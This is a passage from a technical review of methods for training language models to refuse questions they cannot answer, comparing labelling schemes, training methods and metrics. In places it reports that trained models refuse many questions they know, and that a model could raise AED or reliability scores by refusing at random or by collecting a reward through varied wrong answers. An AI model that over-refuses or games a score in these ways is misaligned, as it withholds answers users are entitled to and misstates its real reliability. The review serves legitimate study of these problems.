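Here p(a) is the share of the ten samples that gave answer *a*, and the sum runs over the distinct answers. Entropy is 0 when all ten samples agree and 2.30 (ln 10) when all ten differ. If nine samples agree and one differs,

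u = −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 ≈ 0.33.

If the samples split four, three and three between three answers,

u = −(0.4 × ln 0.4 + 2 × 0.3 × ln 0.3) = 0.367 + 0.722 ≈ 1.09.

The first question gets 0.33 whether the nine matching answers are right or wrong.

Zhang and colleagues rank the training questions by entropy and label the most uncertain half "unsure". A question's label therefore depends on the rest of the dataset. The question with the 4-3-3 split would probably be labelled "unsure" among easy questions, but it could be labelled "sure" among very hard ones. The fixed cut also guarantees errors when the dataset is easy or hard for the model. If the model knows 80% of the answers, at least 30% of all the questions will be labelled "unsure" even though the model knows the answer. If it knows only 20%, at least 30% will be labelled "sure" even though it doesn't know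 the answer.

R-Tuning-U sorts the questions without an answer key, but it still uses one to write the training targets. As in the padding version of R-Tuning, each target contains the correct answer followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure".

| Held-out test | Model | Answer-key labels (AP) | Agreement labels (AP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | OpenLLaMA-3B | 69.41 | 71.98 |
| | LLaMA-7B | 74.61 | 76.44 |
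| | LLaMA-13B | 77.30 | 80.87 |
| MMLU | OpenLLaMA-3B | 24.75 | 25.52 |
| | LLaMA-7B | 68.69 | 67.70 |
| | LLaMA-13B | 77.41 | 72.66 |

Agreement labels scored higher for all three models on ParaRel. On MMLU they scored higher only for OpenLLaMA-3B, whose scores are at the level of random guessing, and almost 5 points lower for LLaMA-13B. The multiple-choice format may partly explain this. With only four options, guesses match more often, and a model that favours one letter can look certain about questions it can't answer.

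A developer could also skip the refusal training and measure agreement between samples when a user asks a question. Zhang and colleagues tested this by sampling ten answers to each test question from a model with ordinary fine-tuning and ranking its majority answers by how many samples agreed. R-Tuning-U scored higher in all six held-out comparisons, including 80.87 against 69.12 for LLaMA-13B on ParaRel. It also takes less computation to run after training, because it doesn't need ten samples per question. Some of its lead may come from a finer confidence scale, since ten samples allow only ten levels and leave many answers tied.

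### Grouping answers by meaning

R-Tuning-U compares answers as text, so "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" count as two different answers. A model that states one fact in ten different wordings gets the maximum entropy. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by grouping the answers by meaning before computing the entropy. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second model judges this, either DeBERTa, a small model trained to recognise implication, or the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

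For each training question, Llama-3-8B-Instruct generates one standard answer at temperature 0.1 and ten samples at temperature 1.0. If the semantic entropy of the samples is above a threshold, the training target is "I don't know the answer." Otherwise, the target is the model's standard answer, so the targets need no answer key either.

Choosing the threshold still requires an answer key. Tjandra and colleagues trained a model at each of nine thresholds from 0.25 to 2.25 and kept the one that did best on 500 validation questions with known answers. A single dissenting sample out of ten is enough for a refusal at 0.25, while all ten have to differ from one another at 2.25.

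They trained separate models on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, BioASQ and SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages, used here without the passages). A further run combined the first three and held out SQuAD. Their measure is the accuracy-engagement distance (AED). With *C* correct answers and *I* incorrect ones on *D* questions,

AED = √[(I² + (D − C)²) / (2D²)].

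Lower scores are better. A model that answers everything correctly scores 0, one that answers everything wrongly scores 1, and one that always refuses scores 0.71.

| Average AED | Semantic entropy (Llama grouping) | Semantic entropy (DeBERTa grouping) | R-Tuning | R-Tuning-U | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset, sentence answers | 0.364 | 0.411 | 0.399 | 0.521 | 0.380 |
| Same dataset, short answers | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.467 |
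| Held-out dataset, sentence answers | 0.406 | 0.432 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.425 |
| Held-out dataset, short answers | 0.473 | 0.482 | 0.508 | 0.485 | 0.525 |

Grouping by meaning matters most when answers are full sentences, where R-Tuning-U did far worse than the untrained model. Short answers vary less in wording, and the three agreement methods score about the same on them.

Semantic entropy with Llama grouping also beat R-Tuning's answer-key labels in 23 of the 26 held-out comparisons. But only the agreement methods had a threshold to tune, so this doesn't show that agreement makes better labels. The gaps were largest after training on Natural Questions or SQuAD. The starting model gets 59% to 71% of SQuAD wrong, so R-Tuning's rule turns most of that training set into refusals. After training on TriviaQA, which the model answers well, the two methods were within 0.01 of each other on every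 held-out dataset with sentence answers. Much of the lead may therefore come from a better-chosen share of refusals.

AED can also reward a model for refusing at random, a weakness that THS avoids. A model that answers every question and gets 30% right scores 0.70. If it refuses half the questions at random, its score improves to 0.65. The situation on SQuAD with short answers was similar. The untrained model scored 0.702, and models trained on other datasets with semantic entropy (Llama grouping) scored 0.608 to 0.628. Refusing more often at random could account for more than half of that improvement. Refusal training did harm where the starting model was already strong. On TriviaQA with sentence answers, the untrained model scored 0.192, better than every model trained on another dataset.

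An and Xu later compared the same three kinds of label on Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, training on ParaRel alone. The scores below are their combined F1 for answering known questions and refusing unknown ones.

| Model | Labels | ParaRel (training dataset) | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Answer key (R-Tuning) | 79.0 | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
| | Agreement in wording | 75.2 | 47.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 |
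| | Agreement in meaning | 76.6 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Answer key (R-Tuning) | 82.7 | 54.4 | 38.7 | 48.3 |
| | Agreement in wording | 70.1 | 51.0 | 46.7 | 47.8 |
| | Agreement in meaning | 76.5 | 45.4 | 47.2 | 54.0 |

The answer key gave the best labels on ParaRel with both models. In the six held-out comparisons, each kind of label came first twice. All three kinds also led to severe over-refusal, with Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA falling from 68.4% to between 20.4% and 26.3%. The choice of label therefore mattered much less than the models' poor transfer.

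### When a model repeats the same wrong answer

The main objection to agreement labels is that entropy is also 0 when all ten samples give the same wrong answer. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025), for example, a model asked "What is a third divided by a half?" repeatedly divided 3 by 0.5 and answered 6 instead of two-thirds.

Both methods would label this question as known. Tjandra and colleagues' procedure would then train the model to answer 6. R-Tuning-U would train it to give the correct answer and add "I am sure", which would teach it to claim certainty about a question it got wrong every time.

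Such errors are common enough to matter. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) counted them on medical exam questions, with eight answers sampled per question, and *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) counted them on 93 items about legal documents, with twelve answers sampled per item.

| Test | Items with full agreement | Share of those that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
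| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% |
| Legal documents, Claude Sonnet | 82% | 7.9% |
| Legal documents, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83% | 14.3% |

The last column shows the share of "known" labels that would be wrong under the strictest possible rule, which accepts only full agreement. This share depends heavily on difficulty. On MedXpertQA, most "known" labels would be wrong. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports a similar rate for recent general-purpose models on 1,700 questions, each presented eight times. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next gave the same answer every time on 46.0% of them, and 18.2% of those answers were wrong.

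Larger models still make errors that repeat in every sample. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took 15 samples per question from nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while errors repeated in every sample stayed about as common or increased slightly, so repeated errors made up a growing share of the mistakes. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found the same pattern on law school admission tests. Frontier models gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of the questions, and when they were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong option each time. An agreement rule would label nearly all of these questions known, including most of the ones the model got wrong. These are reasoning questions, however, and the pattern may be weaker for recalled facts.

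Common misconceptions are another difficult case, because a model can learn them from its training text as firmly as it learns facts. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured how well semantic entropy separates right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA, a dataset built around such misconceptions. Semantic entropy scored 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A confident error doesn't always mean that the model lacks the fact. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then put them in a different setting, such as a child asking for help with a school project. Some answers became wrong, and 10% to 40% of those errors passed the threshold for certainty. This means the prompt used for sampling can affect the label. The study's prompts were designed to cause mistakes, so its figures don't measure how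 common such errors are in ordinary use.

Taking more samples won't help if the model strongly prefers one wrong answer. Comparing its answers with a second model's might, but the evidence is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had a repeated error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found much more overlap on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of 46 questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those, about twice the rate expected by chance. The multiple-choice format probably explains part of the difference, because there are few wrong options.

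### Agreement labels in later training methods

Later work usually combines agreement with a check on correctness. CRaFT uses the model's certainty as a second filter alongside correctness, and Reinforcement Learning from Knowledge Feedback uses agreement to build preference pairs. An and Xu's method, FiSCoRe, rewards the model for saying "sure" when at least five of its ten answers share a meaning, and "unsure" when fewer do. A separate reward for correct answers has four times the weight.

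When An and Xu removed the reward for correctness, the model refused almost every question. It could earn the full agreement reward by giving varied wrong answers and marking them all "unsure". SFT doesn't have this problem, because developers set the labels before training and the model can't change them by answering differently. An and Xu also dropped training questions with a semantic entropy below 1. That removes every question with ten identical answers, including those where the model repeats an error, so their good held-out results are little evidence of how well the method works on such errors.

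A model's confidence in a single answer can also replace the answer key. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, labelled 700 questions by the average log-probability the model gave to the words of its own answer, and trained it to refuse those it was least confident about. They compared this with answer-key labels on six Llama and Qwen models, adjusting the threshold so that both versions answered about the same number of questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, 16.4% of the answers were wrong with confidence labels and 14.9% with the answer key. They found no detectable difference on any of the models, although the test questions came from the same two datasets as the training questions.

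Confidence, like agreement, fails to flag wrong answers that the model is sure of. Asaria and colleagues report that 36% of all items were wrong answers given too confidently to be flagged. This figure can't describe the matched comparison, where the models answered only 8% to 38% of the questions, so it presumably comes from a threshold that let them answer more.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, train mostly on agreement between sampled answers, then use an answer key for a small correction. Their method, EliCal, trains a model to predict a confidence score before it answers. A developer could make the model refuse when this score falls below a cut-off. In the first stage, the target score is the share of 20 sampled answers that agree with the model's main answer. This stage covers more than 560,000 questions and needs no answer key. In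 the second stage, which uses 1,000 questions, the target is the share of answers that are correct.

The first stage teaches the model to report how consistent it is, and the second corrects for its tendency to be consistent more often than it is right. With those 1,000 checked questions, EliCal reached about 98% of its performance with all 560,000 checked. It also predicted correctness better than a model trained on answer-key labels alone when tested on MMLU, which was not in the training data. On the study's ten question-answering datasets, EliCal and answer-key training did equally well when the answer key covered every training question, so EliCal's main benefit on those datasets was needing far fewer checked answers.

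## The Idk dataset: one set of labels, five ways of training

The experiments so far mostly compare labels, and several of them change the training method at the same time. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) kept the labels fixed. They labelled one set of questions for Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model from 2023, and trained the model on it in five ways. Methods that learn from pairs of replies beat SFT on questions like those in training. SFT seemed to do better on a held-out dataset, though much of that reversal comes from how they scored refusals.

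### Ten correct answers out of ten

Cheng and colleagues call their data the Idk dataset, short for "I don't know". They sampled ten answers to each of 87,622 TriviaQA questions. Like Yang and colleagues, they measured expected accuracy, the share of the ten answers that were correct. A question counts as known if this share reaches the Ik ("I know") threshold. The main experiments set the threshold at 1.0, so a single wrong answer makes a question unknown.

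As in Yang and colleagues' ABSOLUTE set, the target reply is one of the model's own correct answers if the question is known and a fixed refusal sentence if it is not. Nine-tenths of the questions were used for training, and the rest were used to choose between versions of the trained model. The test set contains 11,313 other TriviaQA questions, labelled in the same way.

Yang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1, which counts questions as known even if the model rarely answers them correctly. A threshold of 1.0 has the opposite problem of labelling some questions unknown even though the model usually answers them correctly. If the model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, it has only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of giving ten correct answers, so the question has a 65% chance of being labelled unknown. Only 45.05% of the test questions count as known, yet the starting model got 60.35%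 of them right when it gave one answer to each. At least 15% of the test questions are therefore labelled unknown although the model answered them correctly.

Cheng and colleagues chose this threshold for simplicity and describe it as conservative. It also makes the labels sensitive to marking errors. They counted an answer as correct only if it contained the reference answer word for word, so one correct answer in unexpected wording was enough to label a question unknown. This rule agrees with human judges about 90% of the time on TriviaQA and a little over 80% on Natural Questions, so the model probably knows more of the questions labelled unknown in Natural Questions than in TriviaQA.

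### The five training methods

For SFT, Cheng and colleagues trained the model on the whole training set for ten epochs and kept the version that did best on the validation questions.

DPO, best-of-10 and PPO all begin with a warm-up, which is SFT on half of the training data. The warmed-up model then generates several replies to each question in the other half, and Cheng and colleagues arrange these into pairs. They rank a correct answer above a refusal if the question is known, and a refusal above a wrong answer if it is unknown.

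The pairs mainly teach the model when to answer, because none of them compares a correct answer with a wrong one. They also never use a correct answer to a question labelled unknown as the worse reply. SFT, by contrast, trains the model to refuse every such question, even those it answered correctly nine times out of ten. This difference may partly explain why the models trained on pairs refused less often.

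*Direct preference optimization* uses this loss for each pair:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(y₁) / π₀(y₁)) − ln(π(y₂) / π₀(y₂))]).

Here y₁ is the better reply and y₂ the worse one. π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives reply *y* to the question, and π₀(y) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the warmed-up model. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The two models start out identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better reply and halves that of the worse one, the bracket becomes 2 × ln 2, or 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.63.

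This loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two replies, so it can fall even if the better reply becomes less likely, as long as the worse reply's likelihood drops more. Cheng and colleagues found that their DPO model sometimes failed to produce the full refusal sentence, so they added the ordinary SFT loss on the better replies, with a weight of 0.01.

*Best-of-10* leaves the warmed-up model unchanged and uses the pairs to train a reward model. At test time, the warmed-up model generates ten replies to each question, and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. This takes about ten times as much generation per question as the other methods, plus the scoring.

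*Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method that uses the same reward model during training. The model writes new replies to the training questions, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes replies that score better than expected more likely. PPO also limits how much each update can change the model. After training, the model only has to generate one reply per question.

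*Hindsight instruction relabelling* (HIR) is a form of SFT that puts the threshold in the prompt. Cheng and colleagues made ten versions of the dataset, with thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0, and an eleventh in which every target is a refusal. Each question begins with a statement of the model's "knowledge expression confidence level", which is 1.1 minus the threshold, or 0 in the all-refusal version. If seven of the ten sampled answers to a question are correct, the target is an answer at levels from 0.4 to 1.0 and a refusal at levels from 0 to 0.3. A user can then make the trained model stricter or more lenient by changing the level.

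Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, also make strictness adjustable. They train the model to begin each reply with a special token that marks it as a refusal or an answer, and the user chooses how probable the refusal token must be before the model refuses. This threshold is continuous and can be changed without retraining, whereas HIR trains only eleven levels. However, Jain and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests that are incomplete, unsafe or beyond the abilities of any language model, and less on facts that one particular model lacks.

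### Results on TriviaQA

Cheng and colleagues' main measure is the TRUTHFUL rate, the percentage of all test questions that the model either answers correctly or, if they are labeled "unknown", refuses. Wrong answers and refusals of known questions both count as failures.

The paper also gives counts of all four outcomes for the starting model, prompting, SFT and DPO. Its code repository, OpenMOSS's *Say I Dont Know*, has the same breakdown for best-of-10. These figures let us calculate the Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS), which is 0 for a model that refuses at random. The starting model got 60.35% right and 39.65% wrong, so each wrong answer cancels 1.52 correct ones. For DPO, THS is 39.30 − 12.10 × 1.52, or about 20.9.

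| TriviaQA, % of all questions | Correct | Unknown, refused | Known, refused | Wrong | TRUTHFUL | THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.35 | 0 | 0 | 39.65 | 60.35 | 0 |
| Prompt only | 37.36 | 29.58 | 13.75 | 19.31 | 66.93 | 8.0 |
| SFT | 28.57 | 46.19 | 19.24 | 6.00 | 74.75 | 19.4 |
| DPO | 39.30 | 38.59 | 10.01 | 12.10 | 77.89 | 20.9 |
| Best-of-10 | 38.37 | 40.59 | 11.53 | 9.51 | 78.96 | 23.9 |
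| PPO | 35.90 | 40.57 | – | – | 76.47 | – |
| HIR | 27.36 | 48.55 | – | – | 75.91 | – |

The SFT model refused 84% of the unknown questions, but it also refused 43% of the known ones, which the starting model had answered correctly ten times out of ten. DPO reduced refusals of known questions to 22%, and best-of-10 reduced them to 26%.

SFT reduced the model's accuracy from 60.35% to 28.57%, a loss of more than half of its correct answers. Zhu and colleagues later understated this loss by giving the starting accuracy as 45.05%, which is the share of questions labelled known.

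DPO restored many of these answers but also doubled the rate of wrong answers, from 6.0% to 12.1%. Its THS is only 1.5 points above SFT's, so most of the change comes from answering more often, with a small improvement in which questions it answers. SFT with a lower Ik threshold would also answer more often. To show that DPO itself helps, Cheng and colleagues would need to compare the two at the same refusal rate.

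Best-of-10 has a clearer lead of 4.5 points in THS, but it chooses from ten replies, while the SFT model gave only one. Taking the most common of ten replies from the SFT model would show how much of the lead comes from the reward model rather than the extra samples.

Adding the SFT loss to DPO raised the TRUTHFUL rate from 66.14%, slightly below prompting, to 77.89%. Part of this gain may come from the scoring, which recognised a refusal by looking for the fixed sentence and would have counted a refusal worded differently as a wrong answer. When Cheng and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5, the DPO model produced the sentence reliably without the SFT loss, and adding the loss lowered the rate from 74.28% to 72.39%.

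### Why the order changes on Natural Questions

Cheng and colleagues then tested the same models on 3,610 held-out questions from Natural Questions. The starting model is less accurate on these questions, and their rule labels 75.35% of them unknown. The last two columns below show the percentage of unknown questions each model refused.

| | Natural Questions: correct | Natural Questions: unknown, refused | Natural Questions: TRUTHFUL | Share of unknown refused, TriviaQA | Share of unknown refused, Natural Questions |
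|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 19.75 | 41.72 | 61.47 | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| SFT | 15.93 | 53.99 | 69.92 | 84.1 | 71.7 |
| DPO | 20.91 | 45.60 | 66.51 | 70.2 | 60.5 |
| Best-of-10 | 20.55 | 47.40 | 67.95 | 73.9 | 62.9 |
| PPO | 23.13 | 42.08 | 65.21 | 73.8 | 55.8 |
| HIR | 15.40 | 56.90 | 72.30 | 88.4 | 75.5 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 75.35 | 75.35 | 100 | 100 |

DPO, best-of-10 and PPO all beat SFT on TriviaQA, but all three fall behind it here. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preference optimization encourages the model to answer more questions. The last row of the table gives a reason to doubt that training on pairs transfers badly to new data. A model that refused every question would have a TRUTHFUL rate of 75.35% here, higher than any of the trained models, but 54.95% on TriviaQA, lower than all of them.

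The effect is easy to calculate. Let C₁ be the starting model's accuracy and U the share of questions labelled unknown. If the model refuses a share *r* of the questions at random, then

TRUTHFUL = (1 − r) × C₁ + r × U.

On TriviaQA, C₁ is 60.35% and U is 54.95%, so refusing another 10% of questions at random lowers the rate by about half a point. Cheng and colleagues don't report C₁ for Natural Questions, but Zhu and colleagues measured 29.3% for the same model using their own prompts. If C₁ is 29.3%, refusing another 10% at random raises the rate by 4.6 points. SFT and HIR refuse the most, so they gain the most from the change of dataset.

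THS would correct for this, but calculating it requires the number of wrong answers, which Cheng and colleagues don't give for Natural Questions. A rough comparison is still possible. For every 100 questions, DPO gave 5.0 more correct answers than SFT and refused 8.4 fewer unknown questions. With a starting accuracy of 29.3%, each wrong answer cancels 0.41 correct ones. If all 8.4 became wrong answers, the worst case for DPO, and the two models made equally few errors on known questions, DPO's THS would be about 1.5 points higher than SFT's (5.0 − 8.4 × 0.41).

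The same calculation puts best-of-10 about 1.9 points above SFT, PPO about 2.3 and HIR about 0.7. SFT would beat DPO only if the starting accuracy were above 37%, which seems unlikely. Cheng and colleagues' prompts did produce higher accuracy on TriviaQA than Zhu and colleagues', but only by 6 points. Gaps of one or two points on 3,610 questions could easily be chance, so the methods are probably close to equal on this dataset. The results give little sign that training on pairs transfers worse than SFT.

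Zhu and colleagues also criticise the TRUTHFUL rate for treating a needless refusal as no better than a wrong answer. They imagine two models that each answer 30 of 100 questions correctly. One gives 20 wrong answers and refuses 50 questions, and the other gives 15 wrong answers and refuses 55. The second seems preferable, but it scores 75% and the first scores 80%, because ten of the second model's refusals are on known questions. Pan and colleagues object more generally to any measure that changes with the overall refusal rate, as this one does.

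Zhu and colleagues also tested SFT on this model. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat on 10,000 TriviaQA questions with labels based on correctness, using four refusals for every answer. The THS was 19.7 on TriviaQA and 4.7 on Natural Questions, compared with 11.5 and 4.8 when the original model was prompted to admit ignorance. A model that kept every correct answer and refused everything else would have a THS equal to its starting accuracy, which was 54.0 on TriviaQA and 29.3 on Natural Questions. SFT therefore achieved 36% of the possible score on TriviaQA and 16% on Natural Questions, which was held out from training and where SFT did no better than the prompt. This is closer to Xu and colleagues' report that SFT often generalised poorly than to SFT's 8-point lead over prompting in TRUTHFUL rate on Natural Questions.

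The share of unknown questions refused doesn't depend on how many unknown questions a dataset contains, so it can be compared across the two datasets. On Natural Questions it was 10 to 18 points lower for every trained model and slightly higher for prompting. PPO matched prompting on this measure, although it gave more correct answers. Some of the drop may come from less reliable labels on Natural Questions, since correctly answering a question wrongly labelled unknown lowers the share. Without figures for known questions, it is hard to say whether the models became worse at telling known from unknown questions or just refused fewer questions of both kinds.

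HIR refused the largest share of unknown questions on both datasets. It trains on all ten thresholds, so its labels are graded, like those in Yang and colleagues' MULTISAMPLE. Its estimated lead over SFT is only weak evidence that graded labels transfer better, because the lead is small and HIR also trains on each question 33 times (eleven versions for three epochs), compared with ten times for SFT.

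Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on ALCUNA, another held-out set of 8,857 questions about invented entities. The models refused 91.67% of the questions with prompting alone, 92.66% with PPO, and 98% to 99% with the other four methods. The set has no answerable questions, so these results can't show whether the models refuse selectively.

### Model size and the Ik threshold

Cheng and colleagues repeated SFT with two larger Llama 2 models, using labels based on each model's own answers. They also trained the 7B model on labels made for two other models of similar size, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Baichuan2-7B-chat. All results below are for TriviaQA.

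| Model in training | Labels from | Correct | Unknown, refused | Known, refused | Wrong | TRUTHFUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Itself | 28.57 | 46.19 | 19.24 | 6.00 | 74.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | Itself | 33.92 | 41.43 | 17.45 | 7.20 | 75.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | Itself | 57.78 | 22.68 | 10.78 | 8.66 | 80.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Mistral | 18.35 | 50.65 | 27.68 | 3.31 | 69.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | Baichuan | 8.85 | 53.07 | 36.37 | 1.71 | 61.9 |

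They conclude that larger models are better at telling which questions they know. The 70B model has the highest TRUTHFUL rate, but it also knows far more of the answers, and every correct answer raises the rate whether or not the model can judge its own knowledge. Its refusals were no more accurate than those of the smaller models. Of the questions each model refused, 71% were unknown for the 7B model, 70% for the 13B model and 68% for the 70B model. The 70B model had fewer unknown questions to find, so this comparison is slightly unfair to it. It got 87% of the questions it answered right, compared with about 82% to 83% for the smaller two, but its greater knowledge could explain that as well. The model's accuracy before training would help settle this, but the paper doesn't report it.

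The 70B model also needed a different procedure. The version with the lowest validation loss refused many questions it knew the answers to, so Cheng and colleagues used the version from the last epoch instead. They suspect that Llama-2-70b-chat's earlier alignment training caused the over-refusal.

The effect of the threshold is also hard to separate from the scoring. When Cheng and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 1.0, the SFT model gave fewer correct answers, refused more unknown questions and had a higher TRUTHFUL rate. They conclude that a high threshold helps the model distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't. But the test file in OpenMOSS's repository has the threshold in its name, which suggests that the test labels changed too. If so, a higher threshold moves questions that the model usually gets right into the unknown group, where refusing them counts as a success. The TRUTHFUL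 rate could then rise even if the model became no better at choosing which questions to refuse. Scoring every version with THS, which doesn't use known or unknown labels, would avoid this problem.

### Labels borrowed from another model

Training on another model's labels made over-refusal much worse. With Baichuan's labels, the 7B model refused 89% of all questions and answered only 8.85% correctly, less than a third of the share it answered correctly with its own labels. Its THS was 6.3, compared with 13.3 with Mistral's labels and 19.4 with its own.

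One reason is that the borrowed datasets contain more refusals. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained on more refusals refuses more often, whichever model the labels come from. But the borrowed labels also seem to have made the model worse at choosing which questions to answer. A model that refuses more should answer only the questions it is surest of, so its accuracy on those should rise. With its own labels, the 7B model answered 35% of the questions and got 83% of those right. With Baichuan's labels, it answered only 11%, but its accuracy on those was almost the same, at 84%.

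We would expect this from Kang and colleagues' experiment with randomly assigned refusals. Labels taken from another model are much better than random ones, because models of similar size tend to have difficulty with the same questions, but many labels will still be wrong for the model being trained. The target answers for known questions presumably came from that other model too, so some may contain facts that Llama 2 lacked.

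A fairer test would remove refusals from the borrowed datasets until they made up the same proportion as in Llama's own dataset. OpenMOSS has released the datasets for Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral and Baichuan, so another group could run this test without sampling new answers.

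## Reinforcement Learning from Knowledge Feedback: a reward model for refusals

Cheng and colleagues found little sign that training on pairs transfers worse than SFT. In *Rejection Improves Reliability*, Xu and colleagues argue that it transfers better. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Knowledge Feedback (RLKF), builds pairs of replies that reflect what a particular language model can answer, trains a reward model on them, and then uses the reward model to train the language model with PPO.

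RLKF was tested on Llama 2-Chat 7B with arithmetic questions, which have an answer key, and with GSM8K, a set of school maths problems whose answers were kept out of training. RLKF scored twice as high as SFT on GSM8K, but this is weak evidence of transfer because RLKF had trained on GSM8K questions and SFT hadn't.

### Building the pairs

A reward model for refusals should score a correct answer above a refusal and a refusal above a wrong answer. Ordinary preference data doesn't produce this ranking, because it labels both refusals and wrong answers as unhelpful. RLKF therefore samples several answers to each question and builds one preference pair from them.

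| Sampled answers | Better reply | Worse reply |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | Correct answer | Refusal |
| Some correct | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
| None correct | Refusal | Wrong answer |

Suppose the question is 3075 × 8611. If every sampled answer is wrong, the pair ranks a refusal above one of them. If at least one sample gives the correct answer, 26,478,825, the pair ranks that answer above a wrong one and contains no refusal. Questions that the model sometimes gets right therefore give the reward model no direct training on when to refuse. Cheng and colleagues' pairs, by contrast, never compare a correct answer with a wrong one.

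For questions without an answer key, a second rule uses agreement among the samples. The threshold is half the number of samples, rounded up. An answer ranks above a refusal if the most common answer appears more often than this, and below it if that answer appears less often. With ten samples, six matching answers favour answering, four favour refusing, and five produce no pair.

This rule is noisier than the first. It ranks a wrong answer above a refusal whenever the model repeats the same mistake. It also picks the pair's answer at random from all the samples, so even when six of ten agree, the "better" reply has a 40% chance of being one of the other four.

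*Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method with the same name. For questions with mixed samples, it ranked all three kinds of reply, with the correct answer first, an expression of uncertainty second and a wrong answer last. The reward model for Llama 2-Chat 7B ranked replies correctly for 78.9% of known questions and 89.2% of unknown ones, but only 57.6% of mixed ones. Mixed questions may be harder to rank, or the model may have seen too few of them, since they made up only 10% of the training data. The paper mostly tested whether models gave more correct answers, so it provides little evidence about refusals.

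### Training the reward model and the language model

Xu and colleagues started the reward model from Llama 2-Chat 7B as well. They trained it on general preference data, then on pairs from 10,000 arithmetic questions and 2,000 GSM8K questions. For each pair,

loss = −ln σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)),

where r(y₁) and r(y₂) are the scores of the better and worse replies. As with the DPO loss, it falls as the better reply's lead grows.

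PPO then trains the language model on another 3,000 arithmetic questions and 1,000 GSM8K questions. It maximises the average of

r(y) − β × ln(π(y) / π₀(y)).

The second term penalises replies that have become much more likely than they were under the original model, π₀, which limits how far training can move the model from π₀. DPO could use the same pairs directly, as it did in Cheng and colleagues' work, but a separate reward model can also score new replies to questions without pairs.

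### What the reliability score rewards

Xu and colleagues use four measures. Let *c*, *w* and *r* be the shares of questions that the model answers correctly, answers wrongly and refuses. Accuracy is *c*, and

precision = c / (c + w),

truthfulness = c + r = 1 − w.

A model that refuses everything has a truthfulness of 100%. The overall score, reliability, therefore combines truthfulness with accuracy, using the share of questions answered, *a* = 1 − *r*, as the weight:

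reliability = a × truthfulness + (1 − a) × accuracy.

The weighting is meant to push a model that answers nearly everything towards caution and one that refuses nearly everything towards answering. But since *w* = *a* − *c*, the formula simplifies to

reliability = c + a × (1 − a).

The second term depends only on how many questions the model refuses, and it peaks at 25 points when the model refuses half. A model can therefore raise its reliability a lot by refusing at random. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's question), Llama 2-Chat answers almost every GSM8K problem, gets a quarter of those answers right and has a reliability of 26.2. If it refused at random until it answered 62.5% of the problems, its reliability would rise to 39.1.

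The score can also fall when a model makes fewer mistakes. Zhu and colleagues applied it to their two hypothetical models, which each answer 30 of 100 questions correctly. The model with 20 wrong answers scores 55.0, and the one with 15 wrong answers scores 54.8.

### Results on arithmetic and GSM8K

The table also includes the Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS), which is 0 for random refusal. The baseline, the model without a system prompt, got 24.6% of GSM8K questions right and 73.8% wrong, so each wrong answer cancels a third of a correct one. RLKF got 17.0% right and 40.4% wrong, so its THS is 17.0 − 40.4 × 0.333, or about 3.5.

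| | Arithmetic: correct | Wrong | Reliability | THS | GSM8K: correct | Wrong | Reliability | THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 36.1 | 59.4 | 40.4 | 0 | 24.6 | 73.8 | 26.2 | 0 |
| Cautious system prompt | 24.1 | 31.0 | 48.8 | 5.3 | 10.4 | 35.7 | 35.2 | −1.5 |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 37.3 | 54.6 | 44.7 | 4.1 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 32.4 | −3.5 |
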